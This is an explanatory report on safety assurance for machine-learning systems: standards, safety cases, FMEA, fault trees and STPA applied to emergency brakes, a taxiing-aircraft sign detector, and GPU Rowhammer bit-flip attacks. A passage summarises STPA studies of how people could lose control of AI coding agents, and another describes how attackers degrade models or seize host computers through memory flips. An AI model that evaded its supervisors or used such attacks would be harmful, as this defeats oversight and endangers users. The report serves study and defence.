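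Developers treat data much as ISO 26262 treats software. They write requirements for the data set, link each to a safety requirement, and analyse what could be missing or wrong in the data before they train on it. In a separate safety analysis of the trained system, engineers trace test failures to the data, the design or the requirement and decide what to change. They must also report the system's known weaknesses to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can add a safeguard or narrow the operational design domain. After release, the maker collects data from the field, periodically re-examines the safety argument, and repeats the approval for any retrained model before it returns to the road.

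ISO/PAS 8800 relies on each project to make its own safety argument, so the quality of that argument matters a great deal. The standard does not specify what error rate is acceptable or how much data is enough. ISO states that AI's uses vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, to write detailed requirements that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptably low level.

### The safety case

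*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. A safety case contains claims, evidence and the strategy for dividing each claim into smaller ones. It also states each claim's context and assumptions, because a claim about a car on dry roads may be false on ice.

A safety case can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document written to confirm a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues want engineers to start building the case when design begins and keep revising it until the product leaves service. This is harder when the product uses another company's AI model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supplier may update a language model outside the product maker's control, so the maker cannot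 assume that the approved version is the one in use. A detector with fixed weights, stored in a car, does not have this problem until its maker sends an update.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, makes the safety case its central requirement. It does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark. It lists many topics, from sensor cleaning to the behaviour of people near the vehicle, and the developer must cover each one or justify leaving it out. An independent assessor then checks the case. The lists help developers avoid overlooking a topic, but a developer can address every topic and still be wrong about, for example, how often a sensor gets dirty.

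A group at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for the learned component. The designers of SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake, used it. AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, writing requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the product. Each stage supplies a pattern of claims that developers fill in with their own evidence. The first pattern contains an explicit assumption that the hazard analysis has produced the right requirements, so an AMLAS case can be sound while the car is unsafe. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must therefore combine AMLAS with guidance for the whole system.

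### A stop-sign detector from requirement to test

The York group illustrates AMLAS with a camera-based traffic sign detector. Hawkins (2025), a member of the group, applied ISO/PAS 8800 to the same detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body. The analysis starts with the vehicle. Engineers set an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, and estimate how many signs the car will meet and how much distance it needs to stop comfortably on a bad road. They use these figures to require that the model detect stop signs correctly in 95 percent of the images in which one stands within 80 metres on the planned path.

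At 50 km/h the car covers those 80 metres in just under six seconds. The example gives no image rate, but assuming ten images a second, the detector gets about 58 images of the sign and may miss it in three. If engineers count images across all signs together, though, a detector that recognises nineteen signs in every image and never recognises the twentieth also scores 95 percent, and the car drives through the junction at the twentieth. With a limit on misses for each sign, that detector would fail the requirement.

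A further requirement, which Paterson and colleagues state more clearly than Hawkins, is that the detector must report a non-existent stop sign in less than 1 percent of images on the planned route. At ten images a second, 1 percent would mean 360 false detections an hour. If the car waited for three detections in a row before responding, and the errors were independent, a false alarm would get through about once in 28 hours. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign will cause false detections in many consecutive images, so the errors are not independent and the real rate could be much higher. The last requirement is that the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

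The developers then have to turn these rules into something they can measure on a model. Hawkins chooses mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and the fit of the boxes, and sets a minimum of 0.90. For a single type of sign, the score is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of detections that are right) against recall (the share of signs found). A detector that never raises a false alarm but finds only 90 percent of the signs has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and zero beyond, so the area is 0.90 and the model passes. But if its misses are spread evenly over distance, it fails the original requirement of 95 percent. Developers therefore need to show, as Hawkins asks, that the threshold satisfies all three vehicle-level requirements.

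The score must also hold in different conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 types of sign in every combination would take 74,304 images, but the example's data set has only about 52,000. The requirement covers only viable combinations, which lowers the number, but somebody has to decide which ones are viable.

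The images came from Germany, but the car is for Britain. The developers removed German signs that British roads don't have, but the dataset still lacks signs found only in Britain, and it still shows most signs on the right because Germans drive on that side. The developers also merged the rare wildlife warnings into one class, discarded surplus speed-limit signs, and made up for a shortage of heavy rain with synthetic images, some of them from generative AI. People checked a random sample of the synthetic images. Experiments are needed to determine whether synthetic rain affects a detector the way real rain does.

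The developers started from the weights of a detector built for an autonomous truck and trained many candidate models. They kept those that met the requirements on the 20 percent of images held back for internal tests, and chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team then assembled a harder set of images, with combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. A tool called DeepCert showed that the chosen model kept its score of 0.90 until simulated haze reached a level of 0.5. Engineers must know how thick a real fog corresponds to 0.5 before they can use that result. If ordinary British fog is thicker, the vehicle team can restrict where the car drives itself.

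The BSI example leaves hardware faults to other work. Paterson and colleagues also consider the car's computer, which needs a compressed version of the model with less precise weights. This version may perform worse than the one the engineers verified, so they repeat the verification on the car's computer. Their exercise is an illustration of the method, and nobody has reported how a car with this detector behaves at real junctions.

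### A conventional safety function beside the AI

Outside the car industry, engineers often have the easier option of keeping the AI out of the safety function. IEC 61508 already encourages separating a machine's ordinary controls from the safety function, which brings the machine to a safe state if something goes wrong. TR 5469, which ISO and IEC published in 2024, sorts AI by how close it comes to that function.

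| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in a safety-relevant system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Runs in such a system without making automatic decisions, for example to diagnose faults |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop the system; the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop the system; the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically |
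| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Stands outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it |

A second scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop and review a Class I model fully under existing functional safety standards. Those standards cover only part of the work for Class II and do not suffice for Class III. A short formula with three fitted numbers might be Class I, while a large network that processes camera images is much harder to place in Class I. The class matters less at usage level D, because safety does not depend on the model.

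*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system of this kind for ships that take on compressed hydrogen. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps when hydrogen reaches 4 percent in air, the lowest concentration at which it burns. This is safe but costly, so the AI is supposed to warn operators earlier. A group of small neural networks uses data from the first ten seconds of a leak to estimate how fast the gas is escaping. A Gaussian process then forecasts how the cloud will spread and estimates the uncertainty of each forecast. An input guard checks the sensor data, a monitor watches the models, and people in a control room decide what to do.

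The main strength of the design is that the shutdown should still work if the AI fails completely. Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI as level D, but level C seems to fit better. In the draft of TR 5469, one example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and this AI is meant to make emergency shutdowns rarer. Operators who trust a reassuring forecast might also wait when they would otherwise have stopped the transfer by hand. The AI and the shutdown use the same sensor readings, so a faulty sensor can cause errors in both.

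The forecasts are also still rough. The average error in concentration was about 1.8 percentage points, close to half of the 4 percent at which hydrogen becomes flammable. When the forecast is 3 percent, the actual concentration could easily be above that limit. The data came from 32 experiments and simulations of a 5.8-metre channel, not from a ship. With the independent shutdown in place, these errors should mostly cause unnecessary interruptions or late warnings.

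When the AI has to be part of the function, TR 5469 suggests three arrangements, which engineers can combine. A conventional backup can take over when a detector finds a problem, a supervisor can keep the AI's output within safe limits, or several models can vote. Skoglund and colleagues apply the idea of safe limits to an electric car in which a neural network estimates the charge left in the battery. If the estimate is too low, the charger may continue for too long, and the battery can overheat and release gas into the cabin. A monitor tracks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before that happens. Because the monitor is simple, engineers can develop it to a high integrity level.

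The monitor relieves the network of its safety requirements only if it can intervene in every dangerous failure. A check for impossible values will not detect an estimate stuck at a plausible 60 percent. Voltage and temperature measurements help because they reveal the danger directly, regardless of the network's output. Pedestrian detection has no equivalent measurement. Apart from another learned component, few devices can reliably determine whether the shape ahead is a person, and Flehmig and colleagues make the same point about images in general. Conventional backups therefore work well for batteries and gas leaks, but much less well for the perception tasks that led carmakers to adopt machine learning.

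TR 5469 is a guide and contains no binding requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them. In its project notice *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN describes the first part as requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional functions that protect AI-controlled systems, and for AI that helps to develop safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues also describe the standard as under development.

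### Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation applies the same logic more strictly. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and the software standard DO-178C requires developers to trace all the most critical code to requirements. Feakins and colleagues observe that people trust aircraft because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests such as bird strikes are only one step. A trained network has fewer such decisions to inspect because an algorithm sets its weights. The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a separate standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. Europe's aviation regulator began its own guidance with AI that assists a human, which leaves the crew as a backup.

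Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for software. IEC 62304 sets three classes according to the harm a failure could cause. Much of the risk depends on what a clinician does with the output. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI for prostate cancer diagnosis that correctly identified cancer in clinical use but marked too little of the tissue, which was an unexpected hazard. That result would count as a success in an accuracy score. The team returned to the hazard analysis after discovering the problem. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a maker describe future changes to a model in advance, so that an update within the approved plan does not need a new application. Car makers have no equivalent agreement with the US road safety agency, because they certify their own vehicles.

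### The law

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer makes them compulsory. The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They were due to apply to AI embedded in products from August 2027, but an amendment of June 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028 and limited the overlap with product law. The Act already left cars to vehicle approval law, where the European Commission is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account.

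The EU's Machinery Regulation applies to machine builders from 20 January 2027, about eighteen months before the AI Act's duties for products begin. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, even if the maker has followed a recognised standard. This wording plainly covers a model that continues to learn in the factory. It fits a model with fixed weights less well, so the maker of a camera that stops a robot when somebody comes near must first work out whether the requirement applies.

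A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to present a safety case and have their safety management audited. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations was due to vote on it in June.

### What compliance is evidence of

A certificate of compliance shows that a company did certain work and that an assessor found it adequate. The requirements for that work rest on expert agreement. When national standards bodies voted on the draft of TR 5469 between 6 October and 1 December 2023, no trial had shown that products built this way hurt fewer people. AMLAS is in a similar position. Its developers cite uses in health care, cars and aerospace, and are running case studies that should show whether the method is practical and produces a clear safety case, but these studies will not count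 accidents.

Even for the older standards, the effect on safety would be difficult to measure. ISO 26262 appeared in 2011, and in the following years cars also gained better crash structures and automatic emergency braking, so a fall in deaths could not be credited to the standard alone. Companies that adopt a standard early may also have been more careful already. A fair comparison would need similar products developed with and without the standard, and enough hours on the road to observe rare failures.

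Expert agreement is still useful because a committee has seen more failures than any one company and can warn a new team about them. It is less authoritative where experience is limited. IEC 61508's rules for relays and valves draw on decades of failures, but nobody has decades of experience with neural networks in cars. The figures in the stop-sign example, 95 percent and 0.90, come from an exercise on paper.

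## Failure analysis before a product is built

Engineers can change an emergency brake cheaply while it is still a set of drawings, so they try to work out at that stage how it might cause harm. Three methods matter most at this stage. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start from each part and trace the effects of its failure. In fault tree analysis, they start from one hazard and work back to its causes. In Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the commands that people and computers give and work out when each one would be dangerous.

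### FMEA

The National Academies list failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) among the basic tools of safety engineering. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Analysts list what each part has to do and the ways it can go wrong, called failure modes. For each failure mode, they record the effect, the cause and any way to detect it. They score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. The result, called the risk priority number, suggests which failure modes to address first.

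A few rows for the emergency brake might look like this, with invented scores:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Misses a pedestrian in every image | No braking | 10 | 4 | 8 | 320 |
| Camera | Dirt blocks the lens and no warning appears | No braking | 10 | 4 | 6 | 240 |
| Image buffer | Passes on an image half a second old | Late braking | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
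| Warning light | Comes on when the lens is clean | Wasted trip to the garage | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |
| Brake booster | Shuts down after a voltage dip | Longer stop | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 |

Filling in the table makes a team consider every part in turn, including failures that no test of the model would find, such as the old image. The ranking is less trustworthy. Here a needless warning light ranks above a brake booster that shuts down, because the warning is more likely, even though its effect is trivial. A sensible team would read the severity column as well as the total.

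FMEA also takes failures one at a time, so it can overlook small delays that are dangerous only when they add up.

The model's row has a different problem, because it covers failures with causes as different as a pedestrian's unusual coat and a training set without wheelchairs. Rismani and colleagues divide such rows by prompting analysts to consider how a function could fail completely, work only partly, go too far or do something unintended. A pedestrian detector, for example, might find nobody, find only some kinds of people, report posts as people or draw its boxes in the wrong place. The prompts do not identify which kinds of people the detector will miss.

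### A fault tree with numbers

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) recount in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. Analysts put a hazard at the top of the tree and ask what could cause it directly. They ask the same about each cause until they reach events they see no need to break down further. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The smallest combinations of events that produce the hazard are the tree's minimal cut sets. If one of these sets contains only one event, that event can cause the hazard by itself.

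Suppose the hazard for the emergency brake is "no braking for a pedestrian". A demand is an occasion when a collision is imminent, the driver has not braked and the system should. Any of four causes can produce the hazard, so they sit under an OR gate. Using invented figures, in every 100,000 demands the model misses the pedestrian throughout the demand on 10, a sensor is blocked without the car detecting it on 5, the software uses stale data on 2, and the brake command is lost on 1. Probabilities this small can be added with little error, so the brake fails on about 18 demands in 100,000, or one in 5,600.

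Suppose the developers now make the model fail a tenth as often. It then causes 1 failure in 100,000 instead of 10, but the total only halves, from 18 to 9, because the other 8 failures would remain even if the model were perfect.

The blocked sensor has its own AND gate. If dirt blocks the sensor on 1 demand in 1,000 and the car's blockage check misses 1 blockage in 20, multiplying the two gives the 5 in 100,000 above. A check that missed only 1 blockage in 100 would reduce this to 1 in 100,000.

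| Cause (invented failures per 100,000 demands) | First design | Model ten times better | Better blockage check | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses the pedestrian throughout | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Undetected blocked sensor | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Stale data | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lost brake command | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Based on these figures, the team should still improve the model first, because it is the largest single cause of failure. After one tenfold improvement, a second would prevent less than one more failure per 100,000 demands, while the better blockage check would prevent four.

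The calculation assumes that the check misses 1 in 20 of the blockages that occur on the road. If engineers tested it with lumps of mud and most real blockages are thin films of salt, it may miss far more. As with two detection channels, the multiplication would also be wrong if the failures shared a cause, such as a power fault that disables both the lens heater and the check.

The branches can also overlap. A film of salt too thin to set off the check may still blur a distant pedestrian enough for the model to miss them. If the developers measured the model's miss rate on clean images, neither branch includes this failure, and the total is too low. The tree also covers only one hazard, so ghost braking needs a separate tree.

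A fault tree can be useful without numbers. Abbaspour and colleagues drew one for the hazard that their hands-off driving feature could switch on when the car was on the wrong kind of road. They traced the hazard to a possible learning problem in the perception software, so they required the car to use several kinds of sensing to confirm where it is.

### Dangerous commands from working parts

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes the four steps of STPA. Analysts begin by identifying the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that would lead to those losses under worst-case conditions. They restate each hazard as a safety constraint that rules it out, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from pedestrians". They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information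 comes back. For the emergency brake, it would include the driver, the braking software, the brakes and the company that sends updates.

In the third step, analysts take every command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. Four prompts guide the search:

| Prompt | Example for the command "brake fully" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | A pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver has not braked |
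| Somebody or something gives it | The road ahead is clear and a lorry is following closely |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The distance left is already shorter than the stopping distance |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends when the pedestrian leaves the camera's view, although the car is still moving |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. Carlucci and colleagues use four questions from John Thomas, Leveson's co-author. If a car brakes late, for example, the software may have had the right information but made the wrong decision, perhaps because its rule for when to brake assumes a dry road. It may have had the wrong information, such as an old image. The command may have been right but reached the brakes late because of other traffic on the car's network. Or the brakes may have responded correctly while the car slid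 on ice, in which case, as in the first, nothing has broken.

Suppose the designers also let the driver cancel automatic braking by pressing the accelerator, so that people can override a false alarm. If a startled driver's foot slips onto the accelerator in front of a real pedestrian, the braking stops. The detector, the pedal sensor and the brakes have all met their specifications, so an FMEA of the parts has no failure to start from. A fault tree could include the case if an analyst happened to think of it. An analyst using STPA is more likely to find it, because the method requires asking why braking might stop too soon.

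Safety constraints need careful wording. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) applies STPA to an emergency brake with two levels of partial braking and one of full braking. One of its constraints requires a braking signal when an object is approaching and the system detects an imminent collision. A system that never detects a collision would satisfy this constraint even if it never braked. The analysts therefore also need a requirement for detection, and meeting it depends on the model's accuracy.

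STPA also doesn't consider how often a problem would occur. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error, describes STPA as a worst-case analysis. The designers of the emergency brake could use it to find that the accelerator, the blockage check and the model all need attention, but not to decide which one to spend money on.

### Whether a model's errors have a probability

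The fault tree above treats a missed pedestrian like a broken wire, and many safety engineers object to that. Heidy Khlaaf (2023) makes this objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits. Khlaaf explains that FMEA and fault trees were developed for random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic. Khlaaf argues that measuring software as if it failed at random is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind its failures. Learned components make this harder because their designers choose the learning process but do not decide what the component learns from it.

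Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 uses crutches, and the model misses all of these people and nobody else. Its miss rate is 1 in 10,000, as in the tree, but the brake never works for a person on crutches. Near a hospital, where perhaps one pedestrian in 100 uses crutches, the model would miss 1,000 in 100,000. The tree's total would rise from 18 to 1,008, although nothing in the car had changed. Hardware failure rates also depend on the surroundings, since heat and vibration shorten a part's life, but engineers usually know which conditions to worry about.

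The National Academies similarly find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because the components "rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events". They want developers to verify a component's accuracy throughout its operational design domain, so that poor performance on rare cases is noticeable even when overall accuracy is high.

The objection also applies to branches of the tree other than the model. Stale data may come from a software fault that appears whenever the car wakes from a certain mode. In that case, "2 in 100,000" is how often cars wake from that mode and is unrelated to wear.

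Khlaaf instead proposes defining the operational design domain first, then assessing risks inside it with whole-system methods, adding STPA and safety cases to cover interactions between parts. But Khlaaf's framework also ranks each hazard by its probability and severity, and it leaves how to estimate the probability to later research. A team choosing between a better model and a better blockage check still needs to estimate how often each one fails.

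### From a safety target to an error rate

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center starts with the failure rate that the whole product can tolerate. The example is an emergency-braking system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network detects no-entry signs in camera images, and the system warns the crew. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis. The pilots remain the main protection, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once in 1,000 flight hours.

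An earlier safety assessment of the same system used a fault tree to divide this allowance among the parts. It allotted 4 in 10,000 flights to missed signs. An aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight, so the target becomes 2 misses per 10,000 signs.

The design allows the network 12 images in which to detect a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, and the system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot takes to react, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection.

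The system confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if 7 or more detections fail. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the chance of missing it altogether is

P = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches the target of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which brings P down to about 5 in 100,000. The network therefore needs a recall of at least 0.9.

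Pai also calculates how many test images, n, would support such a figure. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a measured average can stray from the true one, gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the error the tester can tolerate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, the tester needs 26,393 independent images.

Pai accepts that a trained network is systematic, since the same image always produces the same answer. The randomness comes from the world, where some images occur more often than others. The network's probability of failure is the sum of the frequencies of all the images it gets wrong. This answers the claim that a deterministic component can't have such a probability. It does not solve the problem of the person on crutches, because the sum changes when the mixture of images changes. Pai acknowledges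 this and asks for a careful description of the operating conditions and of how long they will stay stable.

Pai also acknowledges that the formula treats misses as independent when they are not, because the twelve images from one approach resemble each other. Pai says the assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must use realistic sequences of images to test whether the system meets them. As with the stop-sign detector, a network could meet the limit per image and still miss the same signs every time. If those made up one sign in ten, the system would miss 500 times as many signs as the target allows. This network would pass a test on single images but fail one on whole approaches. To support the target with 95 percent confidence, such a test would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. At 12 images each, 26,393 images cover only about 2,200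 approaches.

The derivation gives developers a recall target with reasoning behind it, which most published targets lack, but meeting that target does not show that the system is safe. The derivation also assumes that the camera works and that nothing else on the airfield looks like a no-entry sign. Pai has not yet included false alarms and calls the current requirements too optimistic. The requirements also depend a good deal on who does the analysis. The earlier assessment of the same system allowed misses in up to 19 percent of images and confirmed a sign after 5 detections.

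### Comparisons of the methods

Few researchers have compared these methods under controlled conditions. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did so in the winter of 2014–15 with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Groups of seven applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand. They identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA but also needed more time. Counting software requirements suited STPA, since fault trees and FMEA come from hardware engineering, and a longer list is not necessarily better. None of the systems contained a learned component.

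Rismani and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image generator for artists. To learn how people build and use such products, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 developers and evaluators. The lead author then applied each method to three stages of the product's life, spending 10 to 12 hours each time. FMEA produced 47 failure modes, with 22 for preparing the training data, 14 for joining the image model to its filters, and 11 for an artist's use of the product. STPA also produced 47 unsafe control actions, with 22, 16 and 9 for the same stages.

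The equal totals mean little, because the lists were not meant to be complete and their entries are different kinds of thing. Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, so the product would serve artists from those groups badly. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. This is to be expected, since the STPA diagram includes people who give instructions. However, one person led both analyses, so ideas could easily have carried over from one to the other.

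Other researchers have adapted STPA for machine learning. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, which also covers the model's development and internal functions, and compares it with ordinary STPA on an emergency brake. DeepSTPA found more hazards, causes and remedies, but took longer. This is unsurprising, because DeepSTPA has more commands to examine and its inventors made the comparison. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) turns STPA into a guideline for AI developers, based on three real cases and a trial with graduate students.

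Developers of general-purpose AI have mostly relied on other approaches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names threat modelling, which maps how a risk might come about, and ready-made lists of risks as the prominent ways of identifying dangers. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions among experts but described no systematic method. Mylius applied STPA to a language-model agent inside an AI company, working from a list of 18 hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) is more general. It tabulates ways people could lose control of an AI system and applies the table to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

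Carlucci and colleagues analysed an AI coding agent at a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They chose not to use FMEA or fault trees because those methods trace harm to the failure of individual parts, and people might lose control of an AI gradually, without any single failure. Using STPA, they identified 8 hazards and about 250 detailed scenarios, which they grouped into roughly 30 general types. Several of these types involve delay. For example, a supervisor may give the right command to stop the agent, but only after the harm has happened. The team lacked the frequency data to rank the hazards and did not check them against a real company's operations. They warn that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly have produced a different list.

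A language model drafted those 250 scenarios, and a separate instance sorted them into types. This saves a lot of labour, but an expert still needs to review the result. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), ChatGPT helped with an STPA of an emergency brake. It suggested plausible problems, such as braking too late or with the wrong force. But in one answer about a brake that is too sensitive, it mentioned worn brakes and poorer performance but not a collision from behind. Current models are far more capable, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a risk that better models do not remove, because it lies in the software around them. Its STPA of an AI-assisted analysis tool found, for example, that the tool might send out a report with unresolved errors, and that somebody could steer the analysis by tampering with the product description.

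Only one of these accounts compares the results with real incidents. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Knowing at the start about the defects they found with STPA "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging for such a modest effort. However, the judgement is Google's own, it concerns reliability rather than physical safety, and engineers who look back at a troubled system may already know where its defects were.

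Rismani and colleagues explain that better checks of failure analysis are rare because the predicted failures have not happened yet. For cars, at least, the predictions could be checked later. Two teams could each analyse a new emergency braking system with a different method, finalise their lists of predicted failures before the car goes on sale, and compare them with recalls and complaints a few years later. The most useful result would be the incidents that appeared on neither list.

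## Experiments with hardware faults

An FMEA table for a car's computer can list "memory returns a wrong weight" as a failure mode, but finding out what the wrong weight would do takes an experiment. In fault injection, researchers introduce faults and watch how the system responds. They have done this to AI hardware by attacking its memory and by simulating defects. One team instead borrowed machines that were already faulty.

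### One flipped bit

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction m. The value of the weight is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14 (01110 in binary) and m is 0. If the top exponent bit flips, e becomes 30 (11110) and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. If the second exponent bit flips instead, the weight shrinks to about 0.002. A flip in the last bit of the fraction changes the weight only slightly, to about 0.5005.

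Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. With a thousand inputs no larger than 1 and weights no larger than 0.5, the sum cannot exceed 500. If a hardware fault changes one weight to 32,768, that weight can outweigh all the others combined, and the model's earlier test results no longer apply.

Tracking can make up for an error that affects only one image, but a flipped bit in a weight stays in memory and affects every image until the computer reloads the model.

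### Attacks on a graphics card's memory

Computer memory holds each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory has to keep refreshing it. If a program activates one row of cells many thousands of times between refreshes, neighbouring rows leak faster and some of their bits can flip. Researchers first described this effect, known as Rowhammer, in 2014.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. The attack targeted four memory banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, and produced eight flips. It produced none on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

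The team then used four of the flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit and cut the classifiers' accuracy from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among the test's thousand categories. The paper's headline loss of "56% to 80%" is in percentage points, and each model lost more than 99 percent of its original accuracy. The other two flips hit the fraction and lowered average accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points, from 71.26 to 71.24 percent. These results come from the most damaging of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. With one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough on average.

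The attacker in this experiment could run programs on the same GPU as the victim and had memory next to the victim's, and the GPU's memory error correction was off. Cloud companies that share one GPU between customers can create these conditions. A car's computer is not shared between customers, so an attacker would first have to get a program onto it through the car's software or network.

Three more attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, followed in 2026. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) summarises them and presents a fourth. All four target the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. A bit flip in a page table can give an attacker access to another program's memory, and from there to the computer that contains the card. The attacker could then alter the braking logic or the safety checks as well as the model. Only some of the attacks work on a computer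 with an active IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on the A6000 | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Image models reduced to guessing |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host computer, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host computer, with the IOMMU off |
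| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host computer, even with error correction on |

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stopped the first four. It stores extra check bits calculated from the data, then recalculates them when a program reads the data. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches shows which one, and the hardware corrects it. If two have flipped, the hardware can detect the error but not locate it. Three flips can produce the same pattern as a different single flip, in which case the hardware changes a bit that was right and records the error as corrected. NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer, and it worked while flips were too rare to fall close together.

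GPUThor produces far more flips because it activates the rows next to its target much more intensively. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues measured between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). The flips included 387 pairs and two triples that each fell within a single 16-byte block, which appears to be the unit that ECC protects.

The team could test ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers switch it on. In four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it did not report as uncorrectable. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until a reset. At about one detected error an hour and 0.3 hours per recovery, a cloud machine would be out of service for roughly five and a half hours a day.

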